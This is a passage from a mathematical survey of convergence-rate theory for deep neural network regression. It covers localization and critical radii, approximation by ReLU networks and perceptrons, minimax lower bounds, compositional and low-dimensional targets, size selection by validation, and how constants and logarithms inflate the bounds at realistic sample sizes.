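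**Comparing the norms.** Let R(r) be the local complexity of the differences f − f* with population norm at most r. The concentration inequality, applied to the squares (f − f*)², shows that with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ), every network within r of the target in the population norm is within 2r of it on the sample. This requires

r² ≥ 18M·R(r) and r² ≥ 14.7M²γ/n.

The first condition holds for radii above the critical radius as Farrell and colleagues define it. The second rules out radii so small that sampling noise alone could make the norms differ.

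**Improving a radius once.** Suppose we know that the fitted network f̂ is within r₀ of the target. At the start r₀ = 3M will do, because predictions are at most 2M in absolute value and the target is at most M. Only the networks within r₀ can then be f̂, and the standard deviation of their excess losses is at most a constant times r₀. The concentration inequality bounds their largest fluctuation by the sum of three terms:

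- a multiple of their Rademacher complexity, which by contraction, the norm comparison and Dudley's integral is of order r₀√(V log n/n);
- a deviation term of order r₀√(γ/n), from the variance;
- a remainder of order γ/n.

Adding the loss of the best network in the class, which contributes order ε² + γ/n, gives

‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ a·r₀ + b,

where a is of order √(V log n/n) + √(γ/n) and b is of order ε² + γ/n. If r₀ is much larger than a and √b, the square root of the right side is a smaller radius than r₀, and we can start again from there.

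Without the variance term, the deviation term would lack the factor r₀, and repeating the step could not bring the squared error below order √(γ/n). With constants set to one, n = 10,000 and γ = 3, this limit is 0.017, while the variance term reduces the corresponding part of the error to γ/n = 0.0003.

**Bounding the critical radius.** Farrell and colleagues define the critical radius r* as the smallest r such that 18M·R(s) < s² for every s ≥ r. Requiring the inequality at all larger radii does the work of the star hull, since a gap in the class can no longer produce a misleadingly small solution. To bound R(r*), they again use the norm comparison, this time with γ = log n. It fails with probability at most 1/n, and in that case they use the trivial bound 3M, which adds only order 1/n. Otherwise Dudley's integral applies, and

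r*² ≤ constant × r*√(V log n/n).

Dividing by r* shows that r* is of order √(V log n/n). If r* is too small for the norm comparison to apply, it is already below order √(log n/n), so the bound still holds.

**Working through the shells.** Choose a final radius r̄ that is larger than r* and a sufficiently large multiple of a + √b. Divide the networks into shells around the target, with outer radii 2r̄, 4r̄, 8r̄ and so on. Now suppose that f̂ lies in a shell with outer radius ρ. The one-step improvement gives

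‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ aρ + b.

The choice of r̄ makes aρ less than ρ²/8 and b at most ρ²/8. The squared distance is therefore less than ρ²/4, so f̂ lies within the shell's inner radius of ρ/2. This contradicts the assumption, so f̂ is not in that shell. Repeating the argument from the outermost shell inward shows that f̂ lies in the ball of radius r̄.

The norm comparison and the one-step improvement must hold in every shell, and each may fail with a small probability. There are l ≈ ½ log₂ n shells, and the total failure probability is at most 6l·e^(−γ). To reduce this to e^(−γ), we replace γ by γ + log(6l), where log l is of order log log n. With M = 1, there are nine shells for a million observations and 18 for a trillion, so log(6l) rises only from 4.0 to 4.7.

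This log log n comes from giving every shell the same failure probability. Jiao and colleagues avoid it by giving the outer shells smaller failure probabilities. In the shell whose excess risk is about 2^j times the smallest, they replace γ by γ + j. The failure probabilities then add up to a constant times e^(−γ), and the extra term j/n is small compared with that shell's excess risk. The earlier star-hull rescaling argument also avoids the log log n, because it treats networks at all distances together.

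### The theorem and its conditions

Inserting the bound of order WL log W for the pseudo-dimension of a ReLU network gives Theorem 2 of Farrell and colleagues. For n large enough, with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ),

‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ C[ (WL log W/n) log n + (log log n + γ)/n + ε² ].

The constant C may depend on d, M and the constants of the loss, but it does not depend on n. The same bound holds for the average squared error at the sampled inputs.

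The first term is the squared critical radius. Its factor WL log W comes from the pseudo-dimension, and its factor log n comes from the covering number. In the second term, log log n comes from the shells and γ from the confidence level. The log log n part is never larger than the first term, so we could absorb it by enlarging C. We can also let γ grow with n without changing the rate, as long as it stays below order WL log W log n. The third term is the squared approximation error.

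The conditions are as follows.

- The data and the loss satisfy the earlier assumptions: independent draws with inputs in [−1, 1]^d, outcomes and target between −M and M, and a Lipschitz loss with quadratic growth around f*.
- The architecture is any feedforward ReLU network that is fixed before fitting. It may depend on n, and the weights may be of any size.
- f̂ minimizes the average loss exactly, over all networks in the class with outputs between −2M and 2M.
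- n exceeds both the pseudo-dimension and (2eM)².

Farrell and colleagues also assume that the inputs have a continuous distribution, but none of the four steps uses this.

In the theorem, ε is the worst-case approximation error over a class of possible targets, still measured by the largest difference at any input. Farrell and colleagues remark that the L2 distance may be enough. It is enough at least in this proof, because Bernstein's inequality for the best network uses only the mean and variance of its excess loss, and the L2 distance controls both. The choice of distance matters if the target has a jump. A ReLU network is continuous, so its largest error is at least half the height of the jump, but its L2 error can still be small.

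The requirement that n exceed V comes from the Anthony–Bartlett bound. It excludes only cases in which the theorem is trivial, since for n < V the first term is larger than a constant and the squared error never exceeds 9M². Jiao and colleagues therefore state their version for all n, with a larger constant. The other requirement needs a small correction because the networks may take values up to 2M. The covering bound should contain 2M in place of M, so (2eM)² should be (4eM)², which for M = 1 is about 118 instead of 30.

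### Covering the parameters instead

We can also cover a network class by covering its parameters. Suppose that every weight and bias lies between −b and b, and that changing each of them by at most t changes the output by at most Λt at any input. A sufficiently fine grid of parameter values then gives a cover of the functions. Jiao and colleagues state the result as

log N(ε) ≤ W log(2bΛ/ε + 1).

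For tanh networks of width H, they quote Λ of order (bH)^L, where L counts the output layer. This grows exponentially with depth because each later layer can magnify a change in an early weight. But only the logarithm of Λ enters the bound, so log N(ε) is of order W(L log(bH) + log(1/ε)), apart from smaller terms.

This method suits smooth activations, for which the known bounds on pseudo-dimension are very large. For a tanh network with the shape of the earlier 21,401-parameter example and weights between −1 and 1, the bound on log N(0.01) is about 508,000 without the unspecified constant in Λ. It rises to about 754,000 if the weights may go up to 10. The pseudo-dimension bound of order W²U² is about 4 × 10¹³ for the same network, so an error bound based on it would need more than ten trillion observations.

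The method fails if the weights are unbounded, because no finite grid can cover them. Restricting the weights also changes the approximation error, because ε becomes the distance to the closest network that satisfies the restriction. For example, the bit-extraction networks need very large weights, so a tight restriction would exclude them.

Parameter covering also handles sparse networks, in which at most s of the W parameters are nonzero. There are at most W^s ways to choose the s parameters, and for each choice a grid has to cover only s values. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore proportional to s instead of W, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on depth.

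Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, work out the critical radius for a class of this kind. They fit a separate network for each point at which they want a prediction, using only the k nearest observations. Their ReLU networks have at most s nonzero parameters, each between −1 and 1, as well as bounded outputs and bounded slopes. Let P be the product of (width + 1) over all layers, including the input and output. Putting a known covering bound for sparse networks into Dudley's integral, they show that any δ ≤ 1 is at or above the critical radius if

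δ² ≥ (2048(s + 1)/k) log(128(L + 1)P²/δ²).

The smallest solution of this inequality has a closed form in terms of the Lambert function, the inverse of x·e^x. It gives

δ_n² ≤ constant × ((s + 1)/k) log(1 + k(L + 1)P²/(s + 1)).

Setting k = n gives the result for a network fitted to the whole sample. Since log P is roughly L log H, the bound is of order s(L log H + log n)/n. For unrestricted ReLU networks, the order is WL(log W)(log n)/n. Bounding the weights therefore replaces a product of logarithms with a sum, and sparsity replaces W with s. The table compares the two formulas, omitting constants, for a ReLU network with 21,401 parameters and a million observations.

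| Network class | Formula for δ_n² | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of any size | (WL log W) log n/n | 8.8 |
| Weights at most 1, all parameters in use | sparse formula with s = 21,401 | 0.84 |
| Weights at most 1, at most 1,000 nonzero | sparse formula with s = 1,000 | 0.042 |

The omitted constants are large (2,048 in the sparse formula), so the values show how the restrictions change the bound but don't estimate the actual error.

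Unlike Farrell and colleagues, Banerjee and Sarkar treat the inputs as fixed and assume Gaussian noise, which allows unbounded outcomes. They use normal variables instead of random signs, and they localize the differences between pairs of networks instead of the differences f − f*. Multiplying the output weights and bias by a number between 0 and 1 keeps a network in their class, so the class of differences between networks is already star-shaped and needs no star hull. The differences f − f* lack this property when f* is not a network. An approximation term accounts for the distance between the target and the class, and the critical radius does not depend on the target.

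Their bound first controls the error only at the k inputs used for fitting. They extend it to the prediction point by using the limit on the networks' slopes and assuming that the target is similarly regular, so that neither function can change much between that point and its neighbors. Farrell and colleagues place no limit on slopes, so they need the norm comparison.

Localization with restricted weights also works for problems other than regression. Lu, Chen and colleagues (*Machine Learning For Elliptic PDEs*, 2021) use sparse networks with bounded weights and a cubed ReLU activation to solve a differential equation from n noisy samples. Among other methods, they analyze the Deep Ritz method, which minimizes an energy that involves the network's gradient. For solutions with β derivatives, they bound the squared error in the function and its gradient by order n^(−(2β−2)/(d+2β−2)), up to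 a logarithm. Earlier work without localization had 4β − 4 instead of 2β − 2 in the denominator. With d = 10 inputs and β = 6, localization improves the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/2).

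## Choosing the network size to get a convergence rate

Two terms in the error bound depend on the size of the network. The statistical term is of order V/n up to logarithms, so it grows with the pseudo-dimension V. The squared approximation error ε² shrinks as the network grows. To turn the bound into a rate, we need to know how large V must be before some network in the class comes within ε of the target. Suppose that V must be of order ε^(−a) for some a > 0. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound becomes

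ε^(−a)/n + ε².

The two terms are equal when ε = n^(−1/(2+a)), and the squared error is then of order

n^(−2/(2+a)).

Every exponent below comes from this formula with a different value of a. Take a = 2 and n = 10,000, so that ε² = 1/V:

| V | Statistical term V/n | Approximation term 1/V | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
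| 200 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

The bound is smallest at V = 100. It rises by a quarter if V is off by a factor of two, and fivefold if V is off by a factor of ten.

### Approximating a smooth function with few parameters

Dmitry Yarotsky showed in 2017 that a = d/β is possible for targets of smoothness β in d variables. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) restates his theorem that a ReLU network with depth of order log(1/ε) and about ε^(−d/β) log(1/ε) parameters can come within ε of any such target at every input. The construction has four steps.

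1. **Squaring a number.** The function g(x) = 2 max(x, 0) − 4 max(x − ½, 0) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it s times gives a sawtooth g_s with 2^(s−1) teeth. The sum x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m differs from x² by at most 4^(−(m+1)), so each further layer cuts the error by a factor of four. Ten layers bring it below 0.0000003.
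2. **Multiplying two numbers.** Since xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²], three squaring networks make a multiplication network, and multiplication networks can compute polynomials.
3. **Approximating locally.** Divide the input cube into cells of side ε^(1/β). Within a cell, a Taylor polynomial of the target is accurate to order ε. There are ε^(−d/β) cells.
4. **Joining the pieces.** Multiply each polynomial by a weight that falls to zero a short distance outside its cell, with the weights adding up to 1 at every input, and sum the results.

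Each cell requires a fixed number of multiplications, and each multiplication takes about log(1/ε) parameters. The subnetworks for different cells run in parallel, so adding cells makes the network wider but not deeper.

The pseudo-dimension is of order WL log W, which here is ε^(−d/β) times logarithms. With a = d/β, the general formula gives

n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

which is Stone's rate up to logarithms. Farrell and colleagues state this as a corollary of their general bound, for a network with about n^(d/(2β+d)) parameters and depth of order log n. They regard it as mainly of theoretical interest, because nobody fits networks with this wiring in practice.

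### Why the first theorem for ordinary networks is slower

Yarotsky's network consists of many small subnetworks with almost no connections between them, whereas a multilayer perceptron is fully connected. Farrell and colleagues embed Yarotsky's network in a multilayer perceptron by setting the weights of the unwanted connections to zero. Where a connection skips layers, they insert extra units that pass the value forward. The resulting perceptron has width H at most WL + U, where W, L and U refer to Yarotsky's network. H is therefore of order ε^(−d/β), up to logarithmic factors.

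But a perceptron of width H has about H² weights between each pair of neighboring layers. Nearly all of them are zero in the approximating network, yet least squares is free to use them, so they all count toward V. Embedding the sparse network thus raises V from order ε^(−d/β) to order ε^(−2d/β). With a = 2d/β, the rate becomes

n^(−β/(β+d)).

Up to logarithms, this is the rate in Theorem 1 of Farrell and colleagues for a perceptron with width about n^(d/(2(β+d))) and depth of order log n. The rate's exponent is what Stone's formula gives for twice as many input variables. The table compares this rate with Stone's rate for d = 4 and β = 2, omitting constants and logarithms.

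| | Sparse network | Perceptron, Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 4 |
| Exponent of the squared error | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Squared error at n = 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| Observations for a squared error of 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Data needed to halve the squared error | 4 times | 8 times |

Another corollary covers perceptrons of fixed width 2d + 10 whose depth grows like n^(d/(2(d+2))). It gives the rate n^(−2/(d+2)), which is Stone's rate for β = 1. The approximation theorem behind it does not give a better bound for smoother targets, so with four inputs the rate stays at n^(−1/3) however smooth the target is.

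Farrell and colleagues pointed out that their proof separates the approximation argument from the statistical one. Anyone who found a better way to approximate smooth functions with perceptrons could use it in the bound and get a faster rate without changing the statistical argument.

### Using every weight of a full network

Kohler and Langer (2019) found such an approximation in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*. Their construction stores a Taylor coefficient in each of the H² weights between two layers.

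The network works like a lookup table. The construction divides the input cube into K^d coarse cells, and each coarse cell into K^d fine cells with sides of order 1/K². The first two hidden layers find the coarse cell that contains the input. The weights leading out of the units for that cell hold the Taylor coefficients for all the fine cells inside it. The next two layers find the fine cell and select its coefficients, and the remaining layers evaluate the polynomial. The error is of order K^(−2β), the width is of order K^d, and the depth is of order log K.

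Reaching error ε therefore takes width ε^(−d/(2β)), the square root of what the embedding needed. Squaring the width now gives V of order ε^(−d/β), so a is d/β again and the perceptron attains Stone's exponent. For d = 4, β = 2 and n = 10,000, the best width is 10, with 100 weights between layers and a squared error of 0.01. Theorem 1 calls for a width of about 22 and guarantees only 0.046. (These figures again leave out constants and logarithms.)

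The approximation holds at every input in the cube, so the high-probability bound of Farrell and colleagues applies to it directly. Kohler and Langer use their own statistical argument to bound the average error over samples. Their argument allows Gaussian noise because they clip the fitted network at a multiple of log n instead of assuming bounded outcomes.

They also give a version with constant width and depth of order K^d. This network has about K^d parameters, so its approximation error is W^(−2β/d) instead of W^(−β/d). For d = 4 and β = 2, an error of 0.01 requires about 100 parameters, compared with 10,000 for the sparse construction. The convergence rate does not improve, however, because the pseudo-dimension grows like WL, which is of order W² at constant width, and this cancels the benefit of using fewer parameters.

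Later work let width and depth vary together. Lu, Shen, Yang and Zhang proved in 2021 that perceptrons of width H and depth L can approximate β-smooth functions with error of order

(HL)^(−2β/d),

up to logarithms, when β is a whole number. Jiao, Shen and colleagues extended this to every β > 0, with a constant that grows polynomially in d instead of exponentially. Their approximation fails on thin strips along the cell boundaries. The strips can have as little total volume as one likes, so they do not affect the L2 error if the inputs have a density. Covering them as well takes a network 3^d times as wide.

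The pseudo-dimension of a perceptron is of order H²L², again up to logarithms. Both terms of the bound therefore depend on width and depth only through the product HL. Setting (HL)²/n equal to (HL)^(−4β/d) gives

HL = n^(d/(4β+2d)),

and the squared error is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for any combination with this product. With d = 4, β = 2 and n = 100 million, the product is 100:

| Width | Depth | Parameters, about H²L | Squared error |
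|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The entries leave out constants and logarithms, so a width or depth of 1 means one that does not grow with n. Jiao, Shen and colleagues count the smaller number of parameters as an advantage of deep networks, but the guaranteed error is the same, and the comparison does not account for how hard each shape is to train.

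### Why no estimator can improve on the exponent

The standard way to prove that no estimator can beat Stone's rate is to construct a large family of targets that no method can reliably tell apart using n observations.

Divide the input cube into m^d cells and place a smooth bump in each, pointing either up or down. A bump of width 1/m whose derivatives up to order β are bounded can be at most of order m^(−β) high. Each cell contains about n/m^d observations. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the average outcome in a cell has a standard error of √(m^d/n). Now choose m so that the height of the bumps equals this standard error:

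m^(−2β) = m^d/n, and hence m = n^(1/(2β+d)).

At this size, any method will guess the direction of a fixed fraction of the bumps wrongly. Each wrong guess costs a squared error of order m^(−2β) in its cell, so the total is of order

m^(−2β) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

For d = 4, β = 2 and n = 65,536, m = 4. There are 256 cells with 256 observations each, and both the bump height and the standard error are 1/16. Even if each bump were a flat shift of that height across its whole cell, the best possible guess of its sign would be wrong in about 16% of the cells, or about 41 of them.

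### Why no network class can approximate faster

The same bumps show that a class's pseudo-dimension V limits how well it can approximate smooth functions, even with unlimited data. Suppose that for every pattern of upward and downward bumps, some network in the class differs from the target by less than the bump height at every input. That network is positive at the center of each upward bump and negative at the center of each downward one. The class therefore shatters the m^d centers, so V is at least m^d. Since the bump height is of order m^(−β), approximating every target to within ε requires V to be at least of order ε^(−d/β).

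So a cannot be smaller than d/β for the full class of smooth targets. Because V is at most of order WL log W, the error of a ReLU network is at least of order (WL)^(−β/d), up to logarithmic factors. Yarotsky's construction achieves this rate with logarithmic depth, and the deep version of Kohler and Langer's construction achieves it with constant width.

This argument requires accuracy at every input. A network with small L2 error might miss some bumps completely, and it was an open question whether this weaker requirement allowed smaller networks. Achour and colleagues proved that for smooth targets it does not. The 2^(m^d) bump patterns contain a subset, still exponentially large in m^d, in which any two patterns differ in at least a fixed fraction of the cells. This gives exp(ε^(−d/β)) smooth functions, up to constants in the exponent, that are at least 3ε apart in L2. If each has a network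 within ε, those networks are at least ε apart by the triangle inequality. But an inequality of Shahar Mendelson's limits the logarithm of the number of such networks to order V log²(V/ε), so V must again be at least ε^(−d/β), up to logarithmic factors.

The choice of distance matters for other targets. Achour and colleagues consider functions of d ≥ 2 variables that never decrease in any variable but may jump. A network of step-function units, however large, cannot approximate all of them with error below ½ at every input. In L2 distance, networks with two hidden layers achieve an error of order W^(−1/(2(d−1))), up to a logarithmic factor when d = 2. For step-function units, V is of order W log W, so a = 2(d − 1), and the general formula gives a squared error of order n^(−1/d).

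The shattering argument also applies to transformers, but less precisely. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (He, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for targets of smoothness β ≤ 1, order ε^(−d/β) blocks are enough for a softmax transformer to reach an L2 error of ε, and at least order ε^(−d/(4β)) are necessary. With d = 4, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 and 10 blocks, ignoring constants. The gap is wide because the known VC bounds for networks with exponentials grow quickly with size.

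### Targets built from functions of few variables

The lower bounds apply to the class of all β-smooth functions. A smaller class may need fewer parameters for the same accuracy, which lowers a. The statistical term does not change, because V depends on the network, not the target.

One such class contains compositions of simpler functions. With four inputs, for example, the target might have the form

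f*(x) = g(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)),

where g, h₁ and h₂ each take two variables and have smoothness 2. We can approximate each component with its own subnetwork and connect the subnetworks in the same arrangement. If g changes by at most C times any change in its inputs, then replacing h by an approximation ĥ and g by ĝ gives

|g(h) − ĝ(ĥ)| ≤ C|h − ĥ| + |g(ĥ) − ĝ(ĥ)|.

The total error is thus at most a constant times the largest component error. Each component needs V of order ε^(−2/2), so a = 1 and the squared error is of order n^(−2/3). For a general target with the same inputs and smoothness, it is of order n^(−1/2). The exponent is also 2/3 for a target that combines 100 inputs in pairs over several levels, while Stone's exponent for 100 inputs is 1/26.

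In general, if component j takes d_j variables and has smoothness β_j, the exponent is the smallest value of 2β_j/(2β_j + d_j). Bauer and Kohler (2019) and Schmidt-Hieber (2020) proved results of this kind for sparse networks. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem specifies how many weights are nonzero but not which ones. Kohler and Langer removed the sparsity condition. Their estimator is an ordinary perceptron fitted by least squares. The user does not have to know which variables belong together, but the width depends on the least favorable pair (β_j, d_j).

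Kohler and Langer motivate the assumption by pointing to technical systems that engineers build from modules. It is hard to check whether the assumption holds for a given data set, and the rate becomes slow again if even one component depends on many variables and is not very smooth.

In an older result, Andrew Barron showed that a single hidden layer of U units achieves a squared error of order 1/U for functions whose Fourier transform has a finite first moment. This corresponds to a = 2 and a rate of n^(−1/2) for every d. But as Kohler and Langer note, the condition basically requires the function to become smoother as the number of inputs grows, so the assumption conceals a dependence on d.

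### Inputs that occupy few dimensions

Real inputs often fill only a small part of the space they lie in. In *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images of 50,176 pixels each. If every pixel counted as a separate dimension, Stone's exponent for β = 2 would be 0.00008, and the bound would hardly fall as the sample size grew.

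Suppose instead that covering the inputs with small cubes of side r takes only about r^(−d*) cubes, where d* is much smaller than d. A network then needs Taylor polynomials only for the cubes that contain inputs. This reduces the number of parameters from ε^(−d/β) to ε^(−d*/β), so a = d*/β and the squared error is of order

n^(−2β/(2β+d*)).

Earlier results of this type required all inputs to lie exactly on a low-dimensional set. Zhang and colleagues allow a fraction τ of the inputs to fall outside it. Because the networks and the target are bounded, ignoring those inputs adds at most 4τ to the squared approximation error. This relaxation relies on measuring the error in L2, since a bound on the largest error would also have to cover the inputs outside the set.

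The resulting dimension d* can depend on the sample size n, because a smaller target error allows fewer stray inputs. For Gaussian inputs whose variances along successive axes decay exponentially, Zhang and colleagues find that d* grows no faster than √(log n), even though the inputs can occur anywhere in the space. If the variances decay only polynomially, d* grows like a small power of n, and the advantage eventually disappears.

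Jiao, Shen and colleagues study inputs on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, of dimension d*. They obtain the exponent above when the inputs lie exactly on the manifold, but d* log d replaces d* in the exponent when the inputs are only close to it. For a four-dimensional manifold in 1,000 dimensions with β = 2, this change lowers the exponent from 1/2 to 0.13.

### Targets that are rough in a few places

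Wavelets efficiently describe functions that are smooth except for jumps at a few points. A wavelet expansion writes a function as a sum of short waves, each with its own location and scale. If the function is flat on either side of a single jump, only the waves that overlap the jump have nonzero coefficients, and there are a few of these at each scale.

Unlike linear methods, networks can take advantage of this sparsity. A method is linear if its prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs, as in kernel regression with a fixed bandwidth. Because the weights do not depend on the outcomes, the method's resolution cannot adapt to where the jumps are.

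Suppose the target is a function on [0, 1] with total variation at most 1, and we estimate it by averaging the outcomes within K equal intervals. If the target jumps in the middle of an interval, the error there is of constant size. The interval has length 1/K, so the integrated squared error is of order 1/K. The statistical term is K/n. Choosing K of order n^(1/2) balances the two and gives the rate n^(−1/2). No linear method has a faster rate over this class.

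A network can put its breakpoints where the function changes. Starting from the left, we place a breakpoint each time the function has moved by 1/K. There are at most about K breakpoints, and a staircase with steps at these points stays within 1/K of the target. A steep ramp made of two ReLU units can approximate each step. So V is of order 1/ε up to logarithms, which gives a = 1 and a squared error of order n^(−2/3). Halving this error takes 2.8 times as much data, compared with four times for the linear method.

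Banerjee and Sarkar summarize the general version, which Taiji Suzuki proved in 2019. His target functions belong to Besov spaces, which measure smoothness on average over the inputs and so allow isolated rough spots. Each wavelet can be approximated by a ReLU subnetwork whose size grows logarithmically with the required accuracy, and least squares over a suitable class of networks attains a rate that no linear estimator can match. The exponent is the usual 2β/(2β + d), where β is now the average smoothness.

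| Target | a | Exponent of the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| β-smooth in d variables | d/β | 2β/(2β + d) |
| Composition, worst component β_j-smooth in d_j variables | d_j/β_j | 2β_j/(2β_j + d_j) |
| β-smooth, inputs near a set of dimension d* | d*/β | 2β/(2β + d*) |
| One variable, total ups and downs at most 1 | 1 | 2/3 (linear methods: 1/2) |

### When the smoothness is unknown

The best network size depends on β, which is rarely known. Suppose we choose the size for an assumed smoothness b. Then V is n^(d/(2b+d)), the statistical term is n^(−2b/(2b+d)), and the squared approximation error is V^(−2β/d) = n^(−2β/(2b+d)). The slower term decides, so the exponent is

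2 min(b, β)/(2b + d).

For d = 4 and a true smoothness of 2, guessing the smoothness correctly gives a rate exponent of 1/2. Guessing 1 makes the network too large and guessing 4 makes it too small, and either error reduces the exponent to 1/3. Farrell and colleagues assume that the target is at least as smooth as the user supposes, and do not address data-driven choices of network size.

Validation solves this problem in theory as well as in practice. Kohler and Langer suggest splitting the sample, fitting networks of several widths and depths on one part, and keeping the network with the smallest average loss on the other. The selection step is simpler to analyze than the fitting because, conditional on the training data, the N candidates are fixed functions. Bernstein's inequality therefore applies to each of them on the m held-out observations without localization.

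Let r̂ be the excess risk of the selected network and r₀ that of the best candidate, and write t = γ + log N. The selected network has the lowest held-out loss. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−γ), therefore,

r̂ − √(2Br̂t/m) − 2Dt/(3m) ≤ r₀ + √(2Br₀t/m) + 2Dt/(3m),

where B is the Bernstein constant and D bounds how far an excess loss can be from its mean. Each square root is at most half the corresponding risk plus Bt/m. Collecting terms gives

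r̂ ≤ 3r₀ + (4B + 8D/3)(γ + log N)/m.

The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm. If each width is double the previous one, 20 candidates cover every width up to about half a million. With bounded outcomes and M = 1, we can take B = 36 and D = 13. For γ = 3 and 500,000 held-out observations, the last term is about 0.002. Apart from the slowly growing log N, this term falls like 1/m. That is faster than any of the rates above, so validation preserves the exponent. Training on half the data raises the error by a factor of less than two, and the gaps between candidate sizes raise it by another constant factor.

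The argument never uses β, so the same procedure adapts to a composition or to low-dimensional inputs, provided one of the candidates has a suitable size. The procedure also makes no assumption about how well training worked, because it compares the trained networks themselves.

Alternatively, we can use all the data for fitting and choose the size that minimizes the average training loss plus a penalty, which is a multiple of V log n/n. If the multiple is large enough that the penalty is at least as large as the statistical error at every size, the selected network's error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off. Unlike validation, this method requires us to set the multiple. The values that make the proof work are so large that they would select networks that are much too small, and smaller values don't have the guarantee.

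Both methods choose one size for the whole input space. In November 2026, Banerjee and Sarkar argued that this is a poor compromise when the target oscillates quickly in one region and is nearly flat in another. For each prediction, they instead train a separate small network on the k nearest observations, so they choose k rather than the network size. They use a rule that originated with Oleg Lepski, which at each point selects the largest neighborhood whose estimate is statistically indistinguishable from the estimates of all smaller ones.

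For targets with local smoothness α ≤ 1, this rule attains a squared error of order n^(−2α/(2α+d*)) at an individual point, up to logarithms, without requiring α or d* to be known. Lepski and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in 1997 that one logarithmic factor is unavoidable when adapting at a point. Validation avoids this factor because it targets only the average error over all inputs.

Banerjee and Sarkar illustrate the problem with 1,000 noisy observations of a function that oscillates rapidly near zero. A single network with 16 hidden units smoothed the oscillations away and had a median squared error of 0.023 over 50 data sets. Local networks with k = 5 reduced this to 0.003. The comparison somewhat favors the local method, because 5 was the best of the fixed values they tried, while they tried only one size for the global network. They argue that a larger global network would overfit the flat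 region.

Suzuki's theorem shows that a single network can adapt to uneven smoothness. This does not contradict them, because the theorem concerns the error averaged over all inputs, which can be small even if the fit is poor in a small rough region. It also assumes a network class whose size already depends on the smoothness. The same is true of a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues, which Banerjee and Sarkar cite, for targets whose regularity varies with both location and scale. In these cases, one can choose the size by validation, but that cannot make the fit accurate at every point.

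## How constants and logarithmic factors change the bound at real sample sizes

The rates above omit constants and powers of log n, which don't matter in the limit but can be millions of times larger than the rate itself at realistic sample sizes.

### Where each logarithm comes from

In the statistical term WL log W log n/n, the factor log n comes from the covering number, and L and log W come from the pseudo-dimension. The depth and number of parameters of the approximating network add further powers of log n. The table shows the number of logarithmic factors in each main theorem.

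| Result | In W | In L | log W | Covering | Clipping | Total power of log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, perceptron | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Farrell and colleagues, sparse network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Farrell and colleagues, fixed width | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Kohler and Langer, perceptron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The log⁵ n factor in the first row comes from embedding Yarotsky's sparse network in a perceptron. His network has depth of order log n, and its parameter count contains another log n. The embedding multiplies the depth by the parameter count, so the perceptron's width contains log² n. Squaring the width gives log⁴ n, and multiplying by the depth gives log⁵ n.

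Kohler and Langer's width contains no logarithm, so the same count gives four factors of log n. The other two probably come from clipping the fitted network's predictions at a multiple of log n, since bounds for squared loss grow with the square of the largest prediction.

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, obtained a log³ n factor for sparse networks whose weights are at most 1. His statistical term is roughly s(L log s + log n)/n, where s is the number of nonzero weights and L is the depth. The factors s, L and log s each contribute one logarithm. The log n term is added to L log s, so it does not raise the power.

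At a million observations, the log log n term from the shells adds only 0.0000026 to the bound. At the same sample size, with d = 4 and β = 2, the failure probability in the perceptron theorem of Farrell and colleagues is about e^(−10¹³).

### The bounds with a leading constant of one

This example uses four inputs, smoothness 2, and leading constants all equal to one. If the target lies between −1 and 1, always predicting zero has a squared error of at most 1, so a bound above 1 is useless.

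| Result | Bound | n = 10⁶ | n = 10⁹ | Below 1 from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, perceptron | n^(−1/3) log⁸ n | 13 million | 34 million | 2 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Kohler and Langer, perceptron | n^(−1/2) log⁶ n | 7,000 | 2,500 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Farrell and colleagues, sparse network | n^(−1/2) log⁴ n | 36 | 5.8 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Schmidt-Hieber, sparse network | n^(−1/2) log³ n | 2.6 | 0.28 | 2 × 10⁷ |
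| Farrell and colleagues, fixed width | n^(−1/3) log² n | 1.9 | 0.43 | 2 × 10⁷ |

Stone's rate without logarithms is 0.001 at a million observations. The perceptron bound in the first row is so large because log⁸ n is about 1.3 × 10⁹ at that sample size. The bound rises with the sample size until n reaches about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, because log⁸ n grows faster than n^(1/3) up to that point. These figures use natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would make the first row 19 times larger, which is one reason not to take a "constant of one" too literally.

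The table also shows that a network with a better exponent can have a larger bound. Kohler and Langer's perceptron attains Stone's exponent of 1/2, while the fixed-width network attains only 1/3, but with these constants the fixed-width bound is smaller until n reaches about 2 × 10⁴⁹.

### A smaller network removes many of the logarithms

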